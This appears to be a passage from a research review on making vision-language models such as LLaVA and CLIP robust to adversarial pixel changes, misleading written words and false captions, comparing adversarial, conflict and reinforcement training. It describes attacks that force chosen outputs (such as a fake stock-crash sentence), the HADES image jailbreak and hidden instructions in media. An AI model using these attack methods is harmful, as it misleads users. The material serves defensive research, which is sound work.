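The search takes a few small steps, each of size α. The picture still looks like the same dog to a person, but the model may now answer "cat". In the second half, the training algorithm updates the weights to make "dog" more likely for the altered picture. The next training step attacks the updated model, so the attacks adapt as the model changes.

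The search finds a harmful change but not necessarily the worst one. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, used two to five search steps in training, then tested their models with attacks of 100 steps or more. Even short searches require a lot of computation because every training image needs one. Wang and colleagues estimate that adversarial training often adds five to ten times the computation of ordinary training.

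### Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet

*Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier methods that reduce computation by starting from the trained CLIP model and training its image encoder a little further on ImageNet.

TeCoA, a method by Mao and colleagues (2023), turns each ImageNet label into a caption such as "a photo of a dog". It then searches for the pixel change that most reduces an image's match with the right caption, and trains the encoder to restore the match.

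FARE, by Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), needs no labels. It trains the new encoder to give the altered picture the same vector that the original CLIP gave the unaltered one:

min over the new encoder of [ max over δ of |CLIP(x) − new encoder(x + δ)|² ]

Keeping CLIP's vectors lets a model such as LLaVA use the new encoder without retraining, but it also means that FARE's objective does not correct CLIP's own mistakes. If CLIP gives an image of a clock with a note reading "taxi" a vector close to the one for "taxi", the new encoder is trained to do the same.

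Both methods reduce CLIP's general ability. When Wang and colleagues tested how well the encoders recognise car models in unaltered pictures, accuracy fell from 77.9% for the original CLIP to 37.8% with TeCoA and 63.8% with FARE. Attacks at 4/255 reduced the TeCoA and FARE scores further, to 8.5% and 12.7%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the encoders overfit to ImageNet, whose pictures are much less varied than CLIP's original training data.

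### Adversarial training from the start

Wang and colleagues instead used adversarial training in both of the main stages of building a LLaVA model.

The first stage trained the image encoder of a CLIP-type model from scratch on captioned web pictures, while the text encoder, already trained on ordinary data, stayed frozen. An adversarial search altered each picture to match the wrong captions in its batch, and the image encoder learned to match the altered picture to its own caption. Most of this training used small pictures and a perturbation budget of 4/255, and the last part used larger pictures and a budget of 8/255.

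The second stage was LLaVA's usual training on questions and answers about pictures, except that the search now altered each picture to make the model predict the wrong next word of the answer. The model learned to predict the right word anyway. Wang and colleagues made one version with a budget of 4/255 and another with 8/255. They also tried this stage on a LLaVA with the ordinary CLIP encoder, but the resulting model didn't work at all.

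The table gives results for COCO captions and VQAv2 questions. The caption score, CIDEr, measures how closely a caption matches human-written ones and can exceed 100.

| LLaVA model | Captions, unaltered | Captions, 4/255 | Captions, 8/255 | VQAv2, unaltered | VQAv2, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP encoder | 121.7 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 71.5% | 0.3% |
| TeCoA encoder | 94.0 | 41.1 | 25.0 | 61.8% | 31.3% |
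| FARE encoder | 106.8 | 52.8 | 30.4 | 66.4% | 30.5% |
| First stage only | 120.1 | 100.1 | 76.4 | 74.8% | 59.6% |
| Both stages, 4/255 | 116.6 | 104.4 | 79.8 | 73.8% | 64.9% |
| Both stages, 8/255 | 108.6 | 95.4 | 81.3 | 69.5% | 61.0% |

An attack that people can hardly notice makes ordinary LLaVA useless at captioning, while the version with both stages of adversarial training at 4/255 keeps about nine-tenths of its caption score. Most of the improvement comes from the first stage, but adversarial training from scratch may not account for all of it, because the new encoder is also larger than the TeCoA and FARE encoders and takes larger images (336 pixels a side instead of 224).

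The second stage matters more when an attacker wants a particular output. Wang and colleagues used ten pictures for each of six sentences they tried to force, such as "Sell your stocks. Financial markets are crashing." At a perturbation budget of 4/255, the attack always succeeded on ordinary LLaVA and never on the adversarially trained models. They then raised the budget to 16/255, at least twice what any of the models had been trained against.

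| LLaVA model | Forced sentence succeeds, 16/255 | Caption score under this attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP encoder | 100% | 0.7 |
| TeCoA encoder | 26.7% | 21.9 |
| FARE encoder | 65.0% | 8.0 |
| First stage only | 55.0% | 18.3 |
| Both stages, 4/255 | 20.0% | 41.2 |
| Both stages, 8/255 | 3.3% | 37.0 |

The last model produced the attacker's sentence in only 2 of 60 attempts. But its caption score fell to 37.0, compared with 107.8 under the same kind of attack with a budget of 4/255, so it often described the picture wrongly even when it avoided the sentence.

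### What lies outside the pixel budget

LLaVA takes in a text t as well as an image, so the second-stage objective is really

min over θ of [ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ, t), y) ]

The search varies δ and keeps t fixed. A false caption changes t without altering any pixels, so no pixel budget covers it, however large. Training against false captions would require a search over texts, which the method above can't do directly because it relies on changing pixel values by small amounts.

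A misleading sign changes pixels by far more than the budget allows. If a pixel on a pale wall has a value of 230 and black ink has a value of 30, writing over that pixel in black changes it by 200 steps, which is fifty times a budget of 4/255.

Raising the pixel budget enough to allow writing wouldn't work. With a budget of 128/255, an attacker could turn every pixel of any picture mid-grey, and no model could learn to recognise a dog in the result. The budget lets an attacker change every pixel by the same maximum amount, but writing changes a few pixels a lot and leaves the dog visible, so a defence against it needs a different set of allowed changes.

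Pixel training may still help with captions or signs, since models often generalise beyond their training examples. The models with both stages resisted many forced sentences at 16/255. But other results show that models can become more resistant to small pixel changes without becoming more resistant to larger ones, or even while becoming less resistant to them.

*Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) measured how far caption scores fell as ordinary image damage became more severe. It compared three versions of LLaVA: one with the CLIP encoder, one with the FARE encoder, and one with an encoder that had undergone large-scale adversarial training.

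| Damage to the picture | CLIP | FARE | Large-scale adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 34% | 56% | 28% |
| JPEG compression | 11% | 8% | 2% |
| Out-of-focus blur | 27% | 61% | 46% |
| Fog | 14% | 84% | 57% |
| Low contrast | 31% | 94% | 96% |

Adversarial training made models more robust to compression and, in the large-scale version, to noise, but much more sensitive to fog and low contrast. Barua and colleagues found that models rely more on the text when the image is less clear, so an adversarially trained model given a foggy photograph with a false caption might follow the caption more often than ordinary LLaVA. This prediction combines results from two studies, and neither tested it.

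Pixel training doesn't seem to weaken the influence of priors either. Wang and colleagues tested models on POPE, a set of questions about whether a particular object is in a picture. On the hardest questions, which are about absent objects that often appear in similar scenes, ordinary LLaVA scored 84.2, the first-stage model 83.2 and the two models with both stages 81.7 and 80.0. In one example, the TeCoA and FARE versions reported a bench in a picture of a child on a scooter, probably because the setting looked like a park.

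An older comparison separates the two weaknesses more clearly. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) tested CLIP models and ordinary ImageNet classifiers with both pixel attacks and written words. Repeated pixel attacks at 8/255 reduced every model's accuracy to between 0 and 2.1%. But with the name of a wrong class written on each picture, the CLIP models did 34.7% worse on average than the classifiers. The classifiers had learned from labelled pictures rather than captions, so their training did little to connect written words with the objects they name.

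Adversarial training on pixels should help when an attacker both alters the pixels and adds a false caption. Under the cue-combination rule, altered pixels weaken or reverse the image evidence, so a false caption can more easily determine the model's answer. An adversarially trained model keeps more of that evidence. This benefit doesn't apply when the attacker only adds a caption, because the image evidence is already intact.

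### Words that appear in attack images

Wang and colleagues noticed that the attack images made for the models with both stages of training seemed to contain parts of the target sentence, although the search only adjusted pixels to make that sentence a more likely output. The letters appeared at 16/255. Wang and colleagues compare this with an earlier finding by Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) that attacks on adversarially trained image classifiers start to make changes that are meaningful to people.

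A likely explanation is that adversarial training blocks the easiest attacks. On an ordinary model, a pattern that looks like faint noise is enough to produce any sentence. Once a model has learned to ignore such patterns, an attack has to use something the model still responds to, and a model that can read responds to words. If so, adversarial training on pixels leaves models open to misleading text in the image, and a strong enough pixel attack will exploit that weakness.

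The observation is suggestive but weak, because it rests on looking at a few pictures. Wang and colleagues write in their figure captions that typographic attacks "emerge" from pixel attacks on their models, but in their fuller description they say only that the pictures "seem" to contain partial text. The strongest model also resisted almost all of these attacks, so the partial text rarely had the intended effect on it. And the goal of the attacks was to make the model output a sentence. A model may reasonably mention the words "Sell your stocks" when it describes a picture with those words written across it, which isn't the same mistake as calling a clock a taxi.

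Under an attack at 8/255, LLaVA with the FARE encoder answered "A Sellwood sign is on the side of the road" for a picture of a motorcycle, instead of producing the stock-market sentence. The attack may have created a pattern that the encoder represented as lettering, or it may have pushed the language model towards a word beginning with "Sell".

Wang and colleagues suggest that training on typographic images might make their models even more robust, but leave this for future work. Others, including Waseda and colleagues, have trained models on such images with good results, but without adversarial training on pixels. *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (2023) reports that a single learned token raised accuracy on real photographs with misleading words by 17.7 points.

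*Aligning Visual Contrastive learning models via Preference Optimization* (2024) trains CLIP on pictures that contain a misleading word. Each picture comes with two captions, and the model learns to prefer the one that names the object over the one that repeats the word. In the best case, the trained model was 19.6 points more accurate than the best earlier defence. This result makes the proposal by Wang and colleagues more plausible, but it doesn't show whether the gains would add to those from pixel training or whether one kind of training would partly undo the other.

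These methods add words chosen in advance, whereas adversarial training searches for the change that hurts the current model's performance most. An equivalent for signs would have to search over words, fonts and positions at every training step.

### Do robust encoders resist written words?

A robust encoder might protect LLaVA from misleading signs even without training on them. Two studies seem to disagree about this, but they tested different things.

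Malik and colleagues took two large encoders adversarially trained on web pictures and then on ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255. They put each one into LLaVA and trained the connector and language model as usual. Against attacks of up to 4/255, the better of the two models scored 76.6 on captioning, compared with 35.1 for FARE and 3.6 for ordinary CLIP.

Westerhoff and colleagues cite this work as evidence that such encoders also resist typographic changes. The evidence comes from HADES, an attack that tries to get harmful answers out of a model by moving the harmful word from the user's request into the picture and adding a harmful generated image. The models never had to name an object with a false label beside it, so the test doesn't measure how they handle a conflict between word and object.

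It also has a confound. A model that can't read the harmful word doesn't know what the request is about, and may give a harmless answer for that reason alone. There is good reason to suspect this, because pixel-trained encoders often read badly. In tests by Wang and colleagues, accuracy on TextVQA's reading questions was 37.0% with CLIP, 26.2% with FARE and 19.5% with TeCoA. FARE's accuracy was 29% lower than CLIP's on these questions, but only 7% lower on VQAv2's general questions.

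The same pattern appears in the results of Malik and colleagues, who also tested Sim-CLIP, another method that fine-tunes CLIP on ImageNet.

| Encoder in LLaVA | HADES attacks that succeed | TextVQA | VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62.4% | 44.1% | 75.7% |
| FARE | 55.9% | 33.4% | 66.6% |
| Sim-CLIP | 55.8% | 24.9% | 65.1% |
| Robust-LLaVA, larger encoder | 48.1% | 24.3% | 68.0% |
| Robust-LLaVA, smaller encoder | 45.4% | 25.1% | 66.4% |

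CLIP reads best and is the easiest to attack, as the confound predicts. But poor reading can't explain all of the difference in resistance, because Sim-CLIP reads about as badly as the two Robust-LLaVA encoders and the attack still succeeds 8 to 10 points more often with it. Some of that gap may come from the harmful image, which doesn't require reading. The table therefore supports the confound but doesn't show how much of the resistance it explains.

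The poor reading probably comes more from ImageNet training than from adversarial training. Malik and colleagues also tested an encoder trained on ImageNet without adversarial training, and it scored only 11.2% on TextVQA. ImageNet's task, naming the main object in a picture, rarely requires reading, so an encoder trained on it from scratch may never learn to read, and one trained further on it may partly forget how.

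The models of Wang and colleagues fit this explanation, because their encoder had no final training stage on ImageNet. With images of the same size, ordinary LLaVA scored 46.1% on TextVQA, the first-stage model scored 45.1%, and the model with both stages at 4/255 scored 44.5%. Because these models resist pixel attacks and can still read, they are the right ones for testing the confound. If they also named the object correctly next to a misleading word, poor reading couldn't be the reason. Wang and colleagues did not report such a test, but RIO-Bench would suit it, since its questions cover both the object and the writing in the same photographs.

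Adding a second encoder that reads text well improves reading but leaves the model vulnerable to attack. When Malik and colleagues combined their larger encoder with ordinary CLIP, TextVQA accuracy rose from 24.3% to 46.2%. But under a somewhat weaker attack at 4/255, the caption score fell from 93.2 to 18.1 because the attack could work through the unprotected CLIP encoder.

### An encoder swap without adversarial training

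Westerhoff and colleagues tested more directly whether resistance to written words transfers from an encoder to the vision-language model built on it. They trained a LLaVA-1.5 model with an encoder called CLIPA, closely following the original training procedure, and compared it with the original LLaVA-1.5, which uses OpenAI's CLIP encoder. CLIPA is similar in design to OpenAI's encoder but was trained on different data, without adversarial training. When tested on its own, CLIPA lost 25 points of accuracy when a handwritten word was visible, compared with 65 for OpenAI's encoder.

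The advantage disappeared inside LLaVA.

| Test | LLaVA with OpenAI's CLIP | LLaVA with CLIPA |
|---|---|---|
| Objects, writing covered | 97.2% | 89.7% |
| Objects, handwritten word visible | 54.7% | 45.5% |
| TextVQA | 46.9% | 45.6% |

The word lowered the first model's score by 42 points and the second's by 44. CLIPA also made LLaVA worse at several general tasks, so its lower score with the word visible is mostly due to weaker recognition rather than greater susceptibility to the word. This was a small experiment, with one seven-billion-parameter language model, two encoders and no tuning of the training settings. It still shows that an encoder's score when tested alone can be a poor guide to how LLaVA will behave with it.

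The first-stage model shows that resistance to pixel attacks carries over from the encoder to LLaVA. Adversarial training on pixels probably helps less against a handwritten note because the two attacks affect the encoder's vectors differently. A pixel attack makes the encoder produce vectors for something that isn't in the picture, so stable vectors solve most of the problem. With a handwritten note, the encoder can correctly represent both the clock and the word "taxi", and a more stable encoder doesn't determine which of them the language model uses in its answer.

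The two encoders also read about equally well, which fits the idea that some apparent resistance comes from poor reading. Researchers can make an encoder more resistant by weakening its ability to read. Dyslexify, the method of Hufe and colleagues, made CLIP somewhat worse at reading. A newer method, in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026), waits until the model is running to suppress the parts of CLIP that process writing. Neither method uses adversarial training on pixels, but a pixel-robust encoder could also appear resistant because it reads poorly. Any claim that such an encoder resists misleading words should therefore include a measure of how well it reads.

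### Altered characters and false statements

If training on altered pixels doesn't cover text, an obvious next step is to train on altered text. Abad Rocamora and colleagues did this for CLIP's text encoder with a method called LEAF. It adapts the FARE objective to sentences:

min over the new encoder of [ max over S′ of |CLIP(S) − new encoder(S′)|² ]

S is the original sentence and S′ is a version with at most k characters inserted, deleted or replaced. In training, k was 1. Characters can't change by small amounts as pixels can, so the search for S′ uses trial and error. It first tries a space at each of 50 random positions and keeps the position where the space does the most damage. It then tries 50 random characters there and keeps the most damaging one.

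A LEAF text encoder makes CLIP more robust to altered text. In a test that sorts news stories by topic, attacks that changed one character reduced the accuracy of a CLIP model with a FARE image encoder from 78.7% to 44.5%. With a LEAF text encoder as well, accuracy under attack was 63.2%. The FARE encoder alone didn't help, since plain CLIP also scored about 45% under attack. This confirms that robustness to altered pixels doesn't spread to altered text by itself, which is unsurprising because the image and text encoders are separate networks.

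Resistance to false statements is a different goal, and in one respect the opposite one. An encoder should give "a photo of a dgo" the same vector as "a photo of a dog", because the two mean the same thing. But it needs to give "a photo of a cat" a different vector, or CLIP couldn't tell pictures of cats from pictures of dogs.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran into a mild form of this problem. Changing one character can turn "cat" into "bat", and training the encoder to treat those two words alike damages it. They therefore ruled out any change that creates a new English word. Without that rule, accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures fell from 74.7% to 65.5% when they used the strongest training attack, and with it the loss was much smaller. They also avoided attacks that replace whole words, citing earlier work in which 56.5% of one method's attacks changed a sentence's meaning, so the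 training deliberately leaves out false statements.

A simpler reason LEAF wouldn't protect LLaVA from false captions is that LLaVA uses only CLIP's image encoder. Captions go straight to the language model, so even a perfect version of LEAF wouldn't change how they are processed. To resist a false caption, the language model has to process the word "cat" in the caption, compare it with the evidence from the picture and still answer "dog".

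## Training on contradictory text

A model that has practised on false captions may learn to discount them. To turn this idea into adversarial training, the search has to vary the text instead of the pixels. Take an image x, a question q with the right answer y, and a set F of passages that say something false about the image. The goal is then

min over θ of [ max over t in F of L(f_θ(x, t, q), y) ]

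The inner search looks for the false passage t that makes the right answer least likely.

With pixels, the perturbation budget settles which changes the attacker may make. Text has no natural budget, so researchers have to decide whether F contains only short false captions or also long arguments and forged expert reports. The objective also has a loophole, because a model that interprets images well could satisfy it by ignoring all text. Closing the loophole takes a second term for true text:

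min over θ of [ max over t in F of L(f_θ(x, t, q), y) + λ × L(f_θ(x, t_true, q), y) ]

A larger λ puts more weight on using true passages well.

Most published methods omit the search for the most damaging false passages. Instead, a language model writes the false passages before training begins, and training minimises the average loss over that fixed set. This leaves out most passages that are rare but very damaging. If one false passage in 50 fools a model about a given picture, a training set with one passage per picture will contain few of the harmful ones.

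### Gains from a fixed set of passages

Fine-tuning on even a small, fixed set of examples helps a lot against contradictory text of the same kind. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 1,000 examples, divided equally among five kinds: text with no image, ordinary questions about an image, and questions with a true, a false or an irrelevant description added, so about 200 examples contained false text. The questions came from VQAv2 but did not overlap with the test questions.

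| Model | | No added text | True description | False description | Irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Before | 79.5% | 92.3% | 28.7% | 79.4% |
| | After | 77.5% | 87.6% | 71.3% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Before | 85.5% | 92.8% | 50.8% | 83.7% |
| | After | 84.2% | 87.0% | 82.7% | 84.0% |

Training raised LLaVA-NeXT-7B's score by 43 points when the added descriptions were false, compared with 6 points from an instruction to focus on the image. It lowered the score by 2 points when there was no added text and by 5 when the descriptions were true.

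Some of the gain carried over to tasks outside the training set. On scanned documents with false descriptions, LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy rose from 10.0% to 42.8%, but with true descriptions it fell from 90.8% to 75.5%. On phishing pages where random Wikipedia text replaced the HTML, Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy rose from 70% to 87%.

Training helped least on math problems with figures. With false descriptions, LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy rose from 19.7% to only 23.5%, and Qwen2-VL-7B's from 28.9% to 40.3%. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the difference between everyday photographs and mathematical figures. Poor reading of the figures probably also limited the gains, since a model that can't interpret an image benefits little from learning to rely on it. LLaVA-NeXT-7B answered only about 35% of these questions correctly from the figure alone, both before and after training.

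### Learning to compare, or learning to distrust text

These results don't show whether the models learned to check a description against the picture or just to give all text less weight. Before training, a true description raised Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy by 7 points over the image alone. After training, it added less than 3 points, so the model had become somewhat more likely to ignore text. LLaVA-NeXT-7B kept more of the benefit, about 10 of 13 points.

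Deng and colleagues argue that training improved the ability to tell true text from false. LLaVA-NeXT-7B's text preference ratio fell from about 86% for both true and false descriptions to 60% for true ones and 20% for false ones.

That gap could arise without any checking, though. The ratio covers only disagreements between image and text. When a true description contradicts the model's reading of the image, that reading is usually wrong, and the model is probably unsure of it. The model is usually right, and more confident, when the description is false. Under the cue-combination rule of Barua and colleagues, a model that gave text less weight would therefore drop false descriptions more often than true ones. Comparing true and false descriptions on images that the model reads with equal confidence would separate the two explanations.

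The mixture of training examples matters. When Deng and colleagues left out the examples without images and kept the total number the same, the model tended to reject text whether it was true or not. Their explanation is that these examples preserve the model's basic language ability. These examples are also the only ones in the mixture whose answers come from text alone.

Popordanoska and colleagues guarded against the same failure when they trained two models to report contradictions. For each training picture, they chose the true or the false caption with equal probability, so a model that flagged every caption would be wrong half the time. They tested the trained models on open-ended questions with both kinds of caption.

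| Model | Training examples | Conflicts reported, false caption | Correct answers, true caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 0% | 92.8% |
| | 15,000, filtered | 76.9% | 91.2% |
| | 30,000, unfiltered | 51.8% | 88.7% |
| mPLUG-Owl-1 | None | 6.6% | 31.6% |
| | 15,000, filtered | 57.5% | 63.1% |
| | 30,000, unfiltered | 50.6% | 75.1% |

After training on contradictory text, LLaVA-1.5 reported three in four conflicts, up from none. Its score on true captions fell by less than 2 points, so it had not simply learned to flag every caption.

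Popordanoska and colleagues conclude that the quality of the examples matters more than their number. LLaVA-1.5 did much better with the filtered half of the data, which fits this conclusion. The results for mPLUG-Owl-1 fit it less well, because its accuracy across both kinds of caption was slightly higher with the unfiltered set (62.9% versus 60.3%).

The prompt for the open-ended questions instructs models to answer "Conflicting information – cannot answer" if the picture and the description contradict each other. So the results of 77% for the trained LLaVA-1.5 and 81% for GPT-5 don't show that a model would report a contradiction without this instruction.

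The only errors in the training captions are false objects and attributes. False positions are harder to detect, at least for models without this training. In a multiple-choice test, GPT-5 detected 68% of them, compared with 87% of false objects and attributes. Popordanoska and colleagues do not report how their trained models perform on false positions.

### Supplying the answer or rewarding it

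The experiments so far used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce answers it is given. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict* compares the two methods on MMMC, its dataset of questions with false premises.

The reinforcement learning in that study gives a reward of +1 if the complete answer means the same as the desired one and −1 if it doesn't, as judged by Llama 3.3. The researchers also tried a prompt that tells the model to check whether the image contains what the question mentions. The table shows how often each model accepted the false premise, as judged by GPT-4o. GPT-4o's judgements are a better check than Llama's because Llama also supplied the rewards.

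| Model | Before | Prompt | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57% | 57% | – | – |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 84% | 85% | 52% | 30% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 67% | 50% | 43% | 31% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 41% | 60% | 33% | 17% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 48% | 37% | 32% | 20% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 71% | 70% | 70% | 57% |

Reinforcement learning had the lowest rate for every model, with 1,000 examples compared with 10,000 for supervised fine-tuning. The prompt helped two models but made the smallest one much worse.

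Reinforcement learning was also less stable than supervised fine-tuning. Over three runs with different random seeds, the rates for the LLaVA and Qwen models had standard deviations of 2 to 5 points, compared with 1 point or less under supervised fine-tuning. InstructBLIP's standard deviation was 18 points. After roughly 300 answers, its responses suddenly grew to the maximum length and filled with repetition. Its average answer-quality score fell from 1.85 to 1.48 out of 4, so its lower rate in the table may partly reflect answers too garbled to accept any premise.

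The researchers kept to 1,000 examples because, they write, longer reinforcement learning makes models collapse. In their own test of longer training, however, LLaVA-NeXT-7B did not collapse. It accepted 64% of false premises after 2,000 practice answers, 40% after 5,000 and 29% after 10,000. The share then levelled off with more practice on the same kind of question, at 31% after 20,000 answers and 26% after 100,000.

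MMMC contains no questions with true premises, so a model that denied every premise would get a perfect result, and the reward does not penalize this. The only check is performance on general benchmarks, some of which are multiple-choice and give a model no chance to deny a premise. Adding an equal number of ordinary questions, as in the training set of Popordanoska and colleagues, would have tested this directly.

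Reinforcement learning can also work with ordinary questions and no contradictory text. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, used it to stop models guessing from the wording of a question. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions about each of 540 images, varying how much each drew on an existing question. The questions written from the image alone were the hardest. Without the images, six open models answered 1 to 9% of the questions correctly.

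The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-4B separately on each kind of question using GRPO, which has the model write several answers to a question and reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. They rewarded correct answers in the right format and kept the vision encoder frozen. Accuracy on 100 held-out images rose by 17 to 27 points, for example from 21.5% to 39.3% on the hardest kind of question. On questions from sources outside the benchmark, accuracy rose from 40.9% to between 48.6% and 58.4%.

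Singla and colleagues acknowledge that the test set is small and that part of the gain may come from better formatting. They regard the outside questions as free of the formatting problem, but a habit of formatting answers correctly can carry over to new questions. The larger problem is the claim that training reduced guessing, because higher accuracy might equally come from better reasoning about what the model had already extracted from the image. Running the trained model without images, or on pictures that contradict its prior, would test the claim more directly. Some of the outside questions come from ViLP, which has such pictures, but the published score combines them with the rest.

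### Damage to other abilities

Conflict training can make a model worse at questions that involve no conflict. After LLaVA-1.5 was trained on CLASH, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 43.9% on OKVQA, a set of questions that need outside knowledge, and from 59.0% to 44.6% on GQA, which tests spatial and other reasoning about pictures. The weaker mPLUG-Owl-1 improved on both, by 9 and 7 points, but its starting scores were so low that almost any practice at answering questions about pictures might have helped.

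LLaVA-1.5 lost less than 2 points on true captions despite its loss of about 15 points, so checking for false alarms is not enough to show that a model has kept its abilities. Popordanoska and colleagues recommend mixing in other datasets to build a general-purpose model. One in five of Deng and colleagues' training examples was an ordinary question about an image, which may explain why their models lost only 1 to 2 points on such questions.

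The results on MMMC also varied by model. Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5 changed little on most of nine general benchmarks, and LLaVA-NeXT-7B improved on HallusionBench, which tests for false claims about images. InstructBLIP lost about half its score on one benchmark after supervised fine-tuning and about three-quarters on two others after reinforcement learning. LLaVA-1.5 thus lost little accuracy after one kind of conflict training but a quarter of its accuracy on standard questions after another, which suggests that the loss came more from the training data and settings than from the model.

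### Shifting a preference or narrowing it

A model can get better at rejecting one source by relying too much on the other. Lee and colleagues tested for this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When the model received one passage as text and a different one as a picture of text, it followed whichever came last. On their sc, negative scores mean the model favours the text, and positive scores mean it favours the picture.

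They tried conflict training with supplied answers and direct preference optimization, which trains the model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The preferred answer was the true one, and the other came from a misleading picture. The table also includes a prompt that asked the model to consider both sources. The starting values for preference training differ slightly from the others.

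| Method | Picture first, before | Picture first, after | Text first, before | Text first, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict training | −69 | −67 | +74 | +52 |
| Preference training | −69 | −88 | +68 | +66 |
| Prompt to use both | −69 | −18 | +74 | +46 |

Preference training moved the model towards the text in both orders, which made the imbalance worse when the picture came first. Conflict training brought both scores closer to zero, but by only 2 points when the picture came first. Like preference training, steering the model's internal vectors made the picture-first imbalance worse.

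Lee and colleagues favour conflict training. They reject prompting because it made GPT-5.4 less balanced, moving it from +2 to +71 with the picture first. That is a good reason not to rely on one prompt for every model, but it doesn't justify choosing conflict training for Qwen2.5-VL, which did better with the prompt in both orders.

The comparison also doesn't show that preference training is the worse method, because the two methods used different data. The preference pairs only taught the model to reject misleading pictures. The conflict training also included pictures with mismatched descriptions, which Lee and colleagues added to encourage the model to compare the two. Preference pairs with as many misleading texts as misleading pictures might also have narrowed the gap.

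A balanced score does not show that the model answered correctly, particularly here, where both passages were false. Lee and colleagues therefore also measured how often the model followed pictures with true passages and pictures with false ones. After conflict training, it followed the false ones less often and the true ones slightly more often, which is better evidence of improvement than the balanced score.

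But the model can only have recognised the false passages by comparing them with what it already knew. Part of the training rewarded it for answering from memory when a picture stated something else. To report a blue banana, a model has to rely on the picture instead. This training could therefore strengthen priors against unusual photographs. Lee and colleagues tested only pictures of text, so their results don't show whether it does.

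### Searching for the worst text

Some researchers have trained models against an opponent that adapts as the models improve, but the opponent doesn't change the meaning of the text. In *Dynamic Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), the opponent is a model that edits the image to add distracting content. The researchers had to train this editor first, because ready-made ones often inserted the object the question was about, which spoiled the question. A search for the most misleading caption would face a similar difficulty, because the caption it finds may be true or may change what the question means.

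*UniGame* (2025) describes an opponent that shifts the image's vectors within a fixed limit. *Adversary-Aware DPO* (2025) searches for damaging changes to the combined vectors of image and text, aiming to make models refuse harmful requests. It avoids searching over actual words because that takes a lot of computation and had given poor results in earlier work. But a small shift in a caption's vectors may not correspond to any sentence, and the change from "dog" to "cat" may be far larger than the shifts the model was trained on. LEAF searches over real characters, but not over false statements.

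According to *A Survey of Generative Categories and Techniques in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025), developers are moving towards a cycle in which automatically generated attacks guide further training. The attacks it describes hide malicious instructions in images, audio or video, which is a different problem from a false description.

A basic search for false captions would not need any new technique. Each round, a language model could write 16 new false descriptions of each picture, and the training could use the one that made the right answer least likely. For the roughly 200 false descriptions in Deng and colleagues' training set, that would mean scoring about 3,200 candidates per round, so computation is unlikely to be the obstacle at this scale. Checking that every chosen description is false and leaves the question intact would be harder.

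The tests of conflict training, like the training itself, use passages that existed beforehand, whereas Wang and colleagues searched for new pixel changes to attack their finished models. Deng and colleagues, Popordanoska and colleagues and the MMMC researchers also tested on the same kind of passage they had trained on. Lee and colleagues used a different dataset for testing, which is a harder test, but they did not choose passages to defeat the trained model either.

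*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that defences often suit one class of attack and may not generalise. LLaVA-NeXT-7B scored 71.3% against one false description per question, which is the most it could score on those questions if an attacker could choose between that description and others. The persuasive arguments in ConText-VQA would be convenient for measuring how much lower the score would be against such an attacker, since they already come in several versions for each question.
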